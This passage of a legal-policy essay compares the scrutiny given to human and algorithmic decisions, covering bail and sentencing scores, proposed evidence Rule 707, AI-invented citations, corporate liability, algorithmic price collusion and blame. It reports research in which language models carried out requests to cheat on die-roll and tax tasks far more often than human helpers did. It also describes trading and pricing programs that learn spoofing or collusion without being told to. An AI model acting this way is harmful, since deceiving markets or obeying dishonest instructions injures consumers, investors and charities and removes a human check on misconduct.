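Most of these warnings would apply to a judge who predicts reoffending from experience. The judge also draws on memories of other offenders, using a method that nobody has validated or can inspect. A Wisconsin judge must explain a sentence on the record, but need not disclose how often their past predictions were right. Researchers sometimes check such decisions, though no judge has to pass a check like this before starting work. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), for example, examines whether magistrates in Harris County, Texas,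 set bail as consistently as a simple formula would.

The extra scrutiny of COMPAS places little burden on judges, so *Loomis* gives them only a weak reason to stop using scores. A judge who relied heavily on the score could still cite the seriousness of the crime, and the record would look the same as if the score had not mattered. An appeals court can check whether the stated reasons are adequate but not whether they decided the case. The same limit applies to checking a loan officer's reasons for refusing credit.

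### Information or cover?

A score can change a judge's decision by providing information. It can also let a judge who follows official advice share the blame if the decision turns out badly. Most studies cannot separate these effects because courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together. Kentucky introduced them at different times, so Albright (2025) could study the recommendation by itself in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

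Before June 2011, a court officer telephoned the judge with details of the case and could mention the defendant's risk level. The judge then set bail within minutes. A new state law required the officer to report the risk level on the call and recommended release without a money payment for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the formula for calculating risk stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk."

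In Albright's model, a judge setting bail weighs the downside of detaining a defendant against the blame if a released defendant misbehaves. To use invented numbers, suppose that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge counts each detention as a loss of 2. Demanding money then has an expected loss of 1. If the defendant has a 15 percent chance of misbehaving after release, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10, release has an expected loss of 1.5, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation to release reduces the loss from blame to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 0.9 and the judge releases the defendant, though the estimated risk is still 15 percent. If recommendations only provided information, judges who already knew the risk level would not change their decisions.

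Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases, comparing low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. After the law took effect, decisions not to require money rose by about 50 percent in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases. A separate comparison of cases just below and just above the 14-point line gave an increase of around 40 percent.

Part of that increase could still come from judges taking in new information, because some may have ignored the risk level until the law made officers mention it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, and concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges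 would hardly have needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

This is good evidence that the recommendation mattered, but weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Albright did not measure how much criticism judges faced or expected. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or disliked departing from a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops the second possibility in theory. The legislature had also chosen the cutoff, and about 90 percent of cases fell below it, although judges had previously released only 32 percent of defendants without requiring money. If judges were protected from blame, that protection may have come more from the law than from the algorithm.

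More lenient bail also did little to reduce jailing. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organization, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail might have paid it and gone home even without the reforms. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

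### What elections change

A harsh recommendation makes a lenient decision harder to defend than if there had been no recommendation, because the judge has to explain why they ignored a warning. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests the effect of scrutiny more directly by using the timing of competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their knowledge of the law and the usefulness of the score probably did not change in that short period. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra compliance probably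 protected the judges more than the public.

Judges should not necessarily override risk scores more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes evidence from 62 judges that the more successful ones may be better at identifying relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. A court that wanted better decisions would need to identify those judges, and elections are a poor way to do that.

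### How Virginia's judges used sentencing scores

Virginia gave judges risk scores for some people convicted of felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, partly by comparing offenders who scored just below the "low-risk" cutoff with similar offenders just above it. In early results that Doleac presented in 2019, scoring just above the cutoff made incarceration 6 to 7 percentage points more likely.

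Judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But this produced no detectable gain in public safety and did not reduce incarceration overall. Stevenson and Doleac reported in a 2019 version of their paper that judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

The two researchers attribute part of the failure to how judges departed from the advice. Judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges also regard it as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges seem to have had aims besides avoiding blame that the score did not measure, such as matching punishment to responsibility. If they had mainly wanted to avoid blame, they should have welcomed the lenient recommendations for older defendants, which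 gave them an official excuse.

### Evidence from a machine without an expert

Unequal scrutiny can also affect how lawyers prove a case at trial. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show that a man on a security video is the defendant, and facial recognition software reports a match. If an expert testifies to the match, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to assess the expert's methods first. Rule 702 does not clearly apply if the witness is a technician who ran the software without knowing how it works. The prosecutor would still have to authenticate the output, which is easier than satisfying Rule 702.

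The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has tried to remove this incentive to leave the expert at home. Under its proposed Rule 707, the output would have to meet the standards that apply to an expert's testimony:

- It would help the judge or jury.
- It would rest on sufficient facts or data.
- Reliable principles and methods would have produced it.
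- It would reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence". The committee's May 2026 redraft covers only artificial intelligence and adds a duty to notify the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reached its result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

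| Who identifies the man | Test now | Test under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| An expert using the software | Rule 702 | Rule 702 |
| A technician who ran it | Authentication; Rule 702 may not apply | The same standards as Rule 702, usually with an expert's explanation |
| An eyewitness | No Rule 702 test; the defence can cross-examine | No change |

The rule would remove the difference in scrutiny between experts and machines but keep the one between machines and eyewitnesses, even though eyewitnesses also make mistakes. The committee's reason is that nobody can cross-examine software. A defence lawyer can ask an eyewitness about the lighting and the distance, and the jury can watch the eyewitness answer.

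### Arguments over Rule 707

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the original proposal because it would stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence is already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases.

According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because it thinks the existing rules for experts can handle sophisticated computer analysis. That is true when an expert testifies, but it is less convincing for the technician, because those rules may not apply to them.

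Other critics objected to the draft's scope. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, complained that it drew an unclear line between machine output and "simple scientific instruments". The committee's example of a simple instrument was a mercury thermometer, which produces no machine output. An unclear line could leave lawyers paying experts to defend evidence that nobody doubts. The redraft's focus on AI helps somewhat, but its definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human purposes.

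The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage the unreliable evidence it was meant to prevent. A rule that sets out how to present AI output without an expert could look like an invitation to do so. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about the law, though lawyers who had never considered the option might still learn of it from the rule. The redraft reduces that risk by normally requiring an expert.

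In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, with exceptions for those that deserve admission. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin's proposal would apply the same rule to that testimony as to testimony about a neighbour's opinion. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination.

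Rule 707 is not in force. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule changes, a party in federal court can try to present AI output through a witness who cannot explain it, and the judge must decide how to apply the existing rules.

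### Disclosing AI and checking the work

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports its claims. The rule applies whether a partner, a junior lawyer or a chatbot wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge needed no special order on AI to fine two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 under this rule over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

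Some judges added their own certification rules for filings prepared with AI. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers in 2023 to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, required lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certification rule but dropped it in 2024 after public comment.

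A duty to check AI output adds almost no work for a careful lawyer, because Rule 11 already requires the checking. A duty to disclose AI use, however, can burden even a lawyer who has verified every word, because the judge may look more closely at the filing or the client may ask awkward questions about the bill. The lawyer can avoid both by writing without AI or by not disclosing its use.

Nondisclosure could also lead courts to check the wrong filings. Suppose lawyers used AI for 50 of 100 filings but disclosed it for only 20, and the judge's staff have time to check 20 closely. If they choose the disclosed ones, they will check the most candid lawyers' work and miss the other 30 filings that used AI. This is a prediction from incentives, and sanction counts cannot test it. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that sanctions for careless AI use are mounting, but that could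 reflect more use, more errors or more checking. A better test would compare false citations before judges in the same court with and without disclosure orders, though undisclosed use would be harder to measure.

A ban on AI can fail to stop its use. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed a flawed 2025 opinion on a law student's use of generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Neals said the student's school strictly prohibited AI in internships. He then banned his staff from using it for research and drafting. However, 60 percent of federal judges in a Northwestern University survey said they had used AI in their judicial work, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*.

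False citations are unusually easy to catch because anyone can look up whether a case exists. A court can therefore punish the error without first knowing whether a person or an AI made it. Willie Epps, a federal judge in Missouri, takes roughly this approach. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that Epps and his staff now examine all filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms," checking both that the cases exist and that they support the argument. The second check takes longer, but it can also catch mistakes by poorly supervised junior lawyers who did not use AI.

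### Legal help for people without a lawyer

A lawyer can use AI to draft a tenant's answer to an eviction case, then check and sign it, but a company that sells the same draft directly to the tenant may be breaking the law. US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which generally includes giving advice about a particular person's case and, in many states, preparing legal documents for them. General information about eviction is usually allowed. The boundary varies by state, and a chatbot easily crosses it because tenants mainly want answers about their own cases.

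DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", planned in early 2023 to have its software coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. Licensing rules restrict who may give legal advice, but the Federal Trade Commission later examined whether the company could back up its claims about quality. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a lawyer, and in 2025 it finalized an order requiring the company to pay $193,000.

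The licensing rules are meant to protect people from bad legal advice, which can make a tenant miss a deadline and lose a home. The tenant may be unable to recognize that the advice is bad. Lawyers owe their clients competence and confidentiality, and clients can sue them for malpractice.

But these protections help only people who have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. For them, banning a legal chatbot does not move the work to a lawyer, so the chatbot should be compared with no help at all. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 tenants have a good defence to eviction and 20 of them would raise it without help. If a chatbot increased that to 60, it would still do much worse than a good lawyer, but it would triple the number of tenants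 who raised the defence. If it misled people so often that only 10 raised it, a ban would protect tenants.

Landlords rarely face the same restriction, because they can more often afford lawyers, who may use whatever software they like. Stanford Law School's *A2J Briefings* cite an account of landlords using AI and automation to speed up eviction filings. They also report that a Georgia Supreme Court committee has recommended licensing nonlawyers to advise on housing and consumer debt cases and help fill out forms. That would give some tenants a cheaper alternative to a lawyer, but it would not settle whether software may give the same advice.

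## Where people carry the heavier duties and AI becomes the easier route

Licensing rules keep legal advice with lawyers by restricting what software may do. Many other laws have the opposite effect because lawmakers wrote them for people. They punish someone who intended harm or knew about it, and they hold a company responsible through its employees. If software does the employees' work, there may be nobody whose intention or knowledge counts, so the company can face less legal risk. The clinic in the earlier example also faced less risk, because its patients could rarely trace an injury to its chatbot.

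### When nobody intended the harm

Suppose a trader at a bank offers to sell 1,000 futures contracts that he does not want to sell. Other traders see the large offer, expect the price to fall and lower their own offers. He buys 50 contracts at the lower price, then cancels his offer before anyone accepts it. This is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so whether a cancelled order is an offence depends on the trader's intent when he placed it.

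A company has no mind of its own, so courts generally attribute to it both what its employees do in their jobs and what they intend, under a form of vicarious liability called respondeat superior. In 2020, for example, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle charges that included spoofing by its traders.

Suppose the bank replaces the trader with a program that learns by trial and error which orders make the most money. Nobody tells it to spoof, but it learns that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them is profitable.

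| Step | Trader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Did misleading orders move the price? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone intend to cancel them from the start? | Yes, the trader | No employee did, and the law does not recognise intentions in software |
| Does that intention count as the bank's? | Yes, through respondeat superior | There is no intention to attribute |
| Is the bank liable for spoofing? | Yes | Probably not |

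Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, describes this gap in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*. He points out that the inquiry ends early even if the company seems, from the outside, to act as purposefully as one that relies on employees. His examples include a trading program that uses inside information and competing retailers whose pricing programs settle on the same high prices.

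The gap has limits. If a programmer designed the software to spoof, the programmer's intention would count as the bank's, as the trader's did. The bank would also be at risk if a supervisor noticed the pattern and left the program running. Some laws require only recklessness or negligence. Regulators can also charge a registered trading firm with failing to supervise its business without proving that anyone meant to deceive the market. But where the law requires purpose or knowledge, the bank has a reason not to look closely at how its program makes money. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but someone has to prove that it was deliberate.

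### Do companies automate to limit liability?

Diamantis predicted that this gap would lead companies to adopt algorithms too early. A safe algorithm takes years to build and test, and a company that expects to escape liability for the algorithm's errors has less reason to wait. He later made the stronger claim, in *Employed Algorithms* (2022), that some corporations "have already discovered this legal loophole" and are rapidly automating to limit their liability.

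That is a claim about motive, while the cases in his related work mainly show how hard it can be for victims to win. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the death of Wanda Holbrook, a car plant worker. In 2015 a robot bypassed safety protocols, entered an area where it was not supposed to be and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to identify an earlier careless act that led to her death.

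In the second case, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the employee who was supposed to be watching the road but not Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A person therefore took the criminal blame for a largely automated system, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

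Neither case suggests that a company chose automation to avoid lawsuits. Running its own self-driving cars could even increase Uber's legal exposure, because the company has long argued that its ordinary drivers are independent contractors, for whom it would usually not be vicariously liable.

The National Security Agency reportedly limited human review to avoid a legal "search", which is closer to what Diamantis describes, but it is a government agency. Nobody appears to have measured how often companies automate to limit liability. Companies also automate to save on wages or to improve speed and accuracy, so buying software reveals little about their legal motives. A study could compare how quickly companies automated similar tasks under laws that require proof of intent and laws that do not.

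### Treating some software as an employee

Diamantis proposes closing the gap by making companies liable for harm caused by algorithms they "employ", as if a human employee had done the same thing. A company would employ an algorithm if it substantially controlled it and benefited substantially from it.

The two conditions come from the usual reasons for holding companies responsible for their staff. A company benefits from its employees' work and is in the best position to correct their behaviour, and Diamantis argues that the same is true of its algorithms. He also proposes that courts infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or software produced it. If a trader's record of cancelled orders would be enough to show intent, so would an identical record from the bank's program.

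This approach would make the company liable without making the algorithm a legal person. An algorithm has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned, so suing it would do little for a victim.

The test is harder to apply when several companies share control. In the warehouse example, a vendor trains the hiring software, the employer chooses which jobs to use it for and can switch it off, and both benefit. A court would have to decide whether one or both "employ" the program, and each company might write its contract to make the other appear to be in control.

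It is also unclear how to judge whether software has been careless. Suppose a driving program crashes half as often as human drivers, but one day hits a cyclist whom almost any person would have seen. The program did worse than a reasonable driver would have at that moment, even though its whole record makes it the safer choice. Holding its owner liable would compensate the cyclist. But if the owner had to pay for nearly all the program's crashes, while a human driver's employer paid only for careless ones, the safer option could cost more.

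In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) later set out criteria that any such scheme should meet, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable software. He found that most available schemes fail them, though he expected their failures to help find a better one.

### No lower duty for using software

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) start from the general principle that people should not be able to get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one. They call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

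The law already has two ways to judge conduct without proving what someone actually intended. It can assume an intention, for example by treating a person who knew that an injury was practically certain as having wanted it. It can also ignore intentions and ask whether the person behaved reasonably, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where a law requires a human to have acted knowingly or on purpose, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where humans are already held to a stricter standard, the same standard would apply to the use of AI, so a company that used AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe those clients the highest standard of care.

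An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Supreme Court uses this demanding test because people who fear lawsuits may stop saying true and useful things. A language model that invents a criminal record for the politician knows nothing in the legal sense, and Ayres and Balkin argue that it has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They would instead ask whether its developer took reasonable steps to prevent defamatory output, such as testing and filtering.

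One objection is that fear of liability can still make the company overcautious, even if its software feels no fear. A developer facing negligence suits might block all answers about politicians' misconduct, including accurate ones that voters need. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights do not normally lead to a different standard from speakers' rights, and that a duty of reasonable care does not require perfection. This answers the legal objection better than the practical worry about overblocking, because a cautious company may block far more than a court would require.

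The principle could also reverse the original imbalance. A bank would be liable for spoofing by its human traders only if someone proved intent, but carelessness would be enough to make it liable for spoofing by a trading program. Some banks might then go back to human traders because their intent is hard to prove. Diamantis avoids this in theory by asking that the same conduct have the same legal result, whether a person or a program did it. Ayres and Balkin accept a stricter standard for software in such cases because they think the main reasons for leniency towards people do not apply to software.

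Congress has considered a similar rule for finance. A 2023 bill by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner would have removed the need to prove intent when AI broke securities law, but would have excused anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. It did not pass.

An objective standard did not help the plaintiff in a defamation case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The court found no proof of negligence and held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact.

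### What existing law already covers

Many claims against companies have never depended on intent. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he took his complaint to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Contract law can also bind a company to deals its software makes. A Connecticut statute, for example, recognises contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms.

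For physical injuries, the main claim is negligence, which requires the victim to show that someone created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, the legal scholar Pinchas Huberman (2021) argues that these claims will sometimes fail, because machines that change their behaviour as they learn can cause harm that no designer or user could have predicted. The victim is then left with the cost. He proposes making whoever deploys an autonomous machine vicariously liable for wrongful harm it causes while deployed.

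In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the better foundation for liability for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, partly because it is flexible and considers the benefits that risky activities bring to others. But he wants courts to change it in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care over some financial and emotional harms if a model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer. A victim could also take a case to a jury without separate proof of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or clearly fell short of legitimate safety expectations. For instance, a pensioner defrauded by software would not first have to find the mistake in its training.

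Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because what they find may become evidence against them. He concludes that governments or independent experts need to check how developers manage risk before harm occurs.

Product liability can let a victim recover damages without identifying a careless person, because it focuses on whether the product was defective. American courts are still working out when software counts as a product. In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

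Under the directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. In the earlier cost model, these rules raise q, the chance that someone proves an error.

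The directive covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. It would therefore help a patient injured by a faulty medical chatbot, but not a job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejected. It also places liability mainly on manufacturers, so a clinic that replaced a nurse with a chatbot would usually not be liable under it unless it had substantially modified the software. The clinic would still be subject to national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

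Existing law therefore covers accidents better than it covers offences that require intent. It also does little about conduct that is illegal only when competitors agree to it.

### Price-fixing without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies only if there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. Two petrol station owners who agree to raise prices therefore commit a crime, but they generally break no law if each watches the other's sign and matches every increase, even though drivers pay just as much.

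Competing owners often find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. One may misread a price cut, or cut prices to take the other's customers. Software can check a rival's price constantly and respond immediately. In simulations, simple learning programs have learned to charge high prices and to respond to undercutting with price cuts of their own, without being told to cooperate. The same rule applies to people and software, but software may be able to keep prices high without the illegal agreement that people usually need.

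In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people can choose whether to use such a program. They put 300 participants in laboratory markets, each with two sellers and 60 simulated customers who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay at most 4. If both sellers charged 4, they split the customers and each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, that seller got all 60 customers and earned 180.

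The program had learned in simulations to charge 4 and to punish a price cut by charging 1 in the next round. If both sellers then charged 1, they earned 30 each, and the program returned to 4. So a seller who undercut it earned 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4. Participants learned how the program had previously performed, and they practised against it.

One hundred participants always set their own prices. Another hundred could hand their pricing to the program for a whole game, and the rest could ask it for recommendations they could ignore. Between 45 and 86 percent chose the program, depending on the game and the conditions, and more people used it when they could ignore its recommendations.

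In the first of five games, the average market price was about 3.2 where people could hand over control to a program and 2.5 where they had no program. By the last game this had reversed, and prices averaged about 3.1 without the program, 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. Two programs would have kept the price at 4, but about half of the markets with full delegation paired a program with a person. Participants who received recommendations often overrode them, and after a round of punishment they frequently failed to return to the high price.

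The experiment therefore suggests that the danger of pricing software depends on how many competitors use it and whether they let it set prices without intervening. Evidence from real markets is less reassuring, because research on German petrol stations found that in places with two stations, profit margins rose only where both had apparently adopted pricing software. A company with money at stake every day may also learn to trust a profitable program, while a laboratory participant has only a few games to learn this. Normann and colleagues did not test whether participants would choose software to avoid antitrust law, since nobody in the experiment risked punishment for agreeing on a price.

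### Statutes and settlements on shared pricing software

Competitors can also coordinate by using the same vendor. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and that RealPage used the data to help them raise rents. Prosecutors could describe this sharing through a common vendor as an agreement.

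Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents. Any confidential data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor would check its compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no fine. In a separate class action, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay tenants over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US apartment manager.

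Competitors do not break federal antitrust law just by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same program, which did not pass confidential information from one hotel to another.

Two states have since made such cases easier. New York bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines and analyses data from several landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all kinds of goods and services. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It also lets plaintiffs sue without alleging facts that rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

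These laws narrow the gap where companies share software or data. They would generally not apply to two petrol stations using separate learning programs from different vendors, each trained on public prices. If those programs learned to keep prices high, antitrust authorities would still have to show that the stations had an agreement.

### Does software reduce the blame?

Public anger can hurt a company as much as a lawsuit, so a company may also prefer software if people forgive its mistakes more readily. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies that tested whether people do. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that this was because a human resources specialist had rated women's applications lower, and half that an algorithm had.

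Participants' outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. They also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 had shown no significant difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues registered a plan to recruit more people. Five further studies found the same pattern, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain. In the last of the eight studies, participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

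A score of 61 is still a good deal of anger, and participants praised a company less when its algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. The advantage of using an algorithm also depends on the decision. CU Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research in which people thought it fairer for an insurer to charge demographic groups different prices if an algorithm set them. They did not show the same tolerance for surge pricing, such as higher taxi fares at busy times.

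In other experiments, the person involved gets no such benefit. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people punished selfish decisions about equally whether the decision-maker had followed advice from an AI or from a person, but considered those who had followed the AI more responsible than those who had followed a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* also found that working alongside an AI can leave the human with more of the responsibility. A company that uses software might therefore attract less anger, while the employee who works with the software attracts more.

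A lawsuit's outcome depends on where jurors put the blame once they learn that software cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide blame for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first the jurors could blame the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, or the AI itself, and 36 percent gave some of the blame to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

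Some of the AI's share of the fault went to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The company was then liable for less than if it had absorbed the whole share. Suppose a juror assigns the victim 10 percent of the fault and the AI 20 percent. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would recover $90,000 if the company absorbed the AI's share, but only $70,000 if the victim did. In a few states, a victim with any fault may recover nothing.

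The experiment did not test a version in which an employee did what the AI did, so it does not show that a company pays less overall by using software. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full award from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. That would help victims if the user could not pay, but it would not restore money they lost because jurors shifted fault to them.

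### Asking a machine to cheat

Using software can also change how people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people play a game in which they reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point. Anyone could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a machine to do it.

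| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants using the dial could ask for dishonesty without describing it. The bank's situation in the spoofing example is similar, since managers tell a program to make money and never mention cancelled orders. The vaguer the instruction, the harder it is to prove that anyone intended what followed. But software may leave more evidence than an employee would, such as a saved record of where someone set the dial.

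In a second study of 801 people, those with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whatever the method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the method made cheating easier to deny. The chance to hide a dishonest request did not attract people to the machine, at least when only a few cents were at stake. After later experiments, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

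In another experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for machines and for human helpers. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. The main difference was in compliance. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. Many human helpers reported honestly instead, even though they would have earned more by obeying.

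The results were similar when participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and people to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the two tasks, human helpers carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, compared with 60 to 95 percent for the machines. Adding an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the user's instructions reduced compliance most.

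The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the comparison points to a safeguard that a company can lose through automation. A manager who wants records falsified has to ask employees, any of whom might refuse or report the request. If software complies more readily, the manager has fewer people to persuade, and investigators may have fewer witnesses.

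## Designing oversight that does not reward switching

As in the earlier cost model, an institution should expect equally severe consequences for the same harm, whether a person or a program caused it. This does not require identical procedures, because a yearly statistical audit can reveal a great deal about a program that scores thousands of applicants but almost nothing about a manager who sees ten.

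### Whether software should carry extra duties

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law already favours human decision-makers too much. She says legislators ask how AI can fail but not how often the people it would replace fail. She would compare the two on six points: performance, the number of people each can serve, how well decisions can be explained, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where AI does better, she wants people to have a right to demand it and institutions a duty to use it, sometimes with a ban on human intervention.

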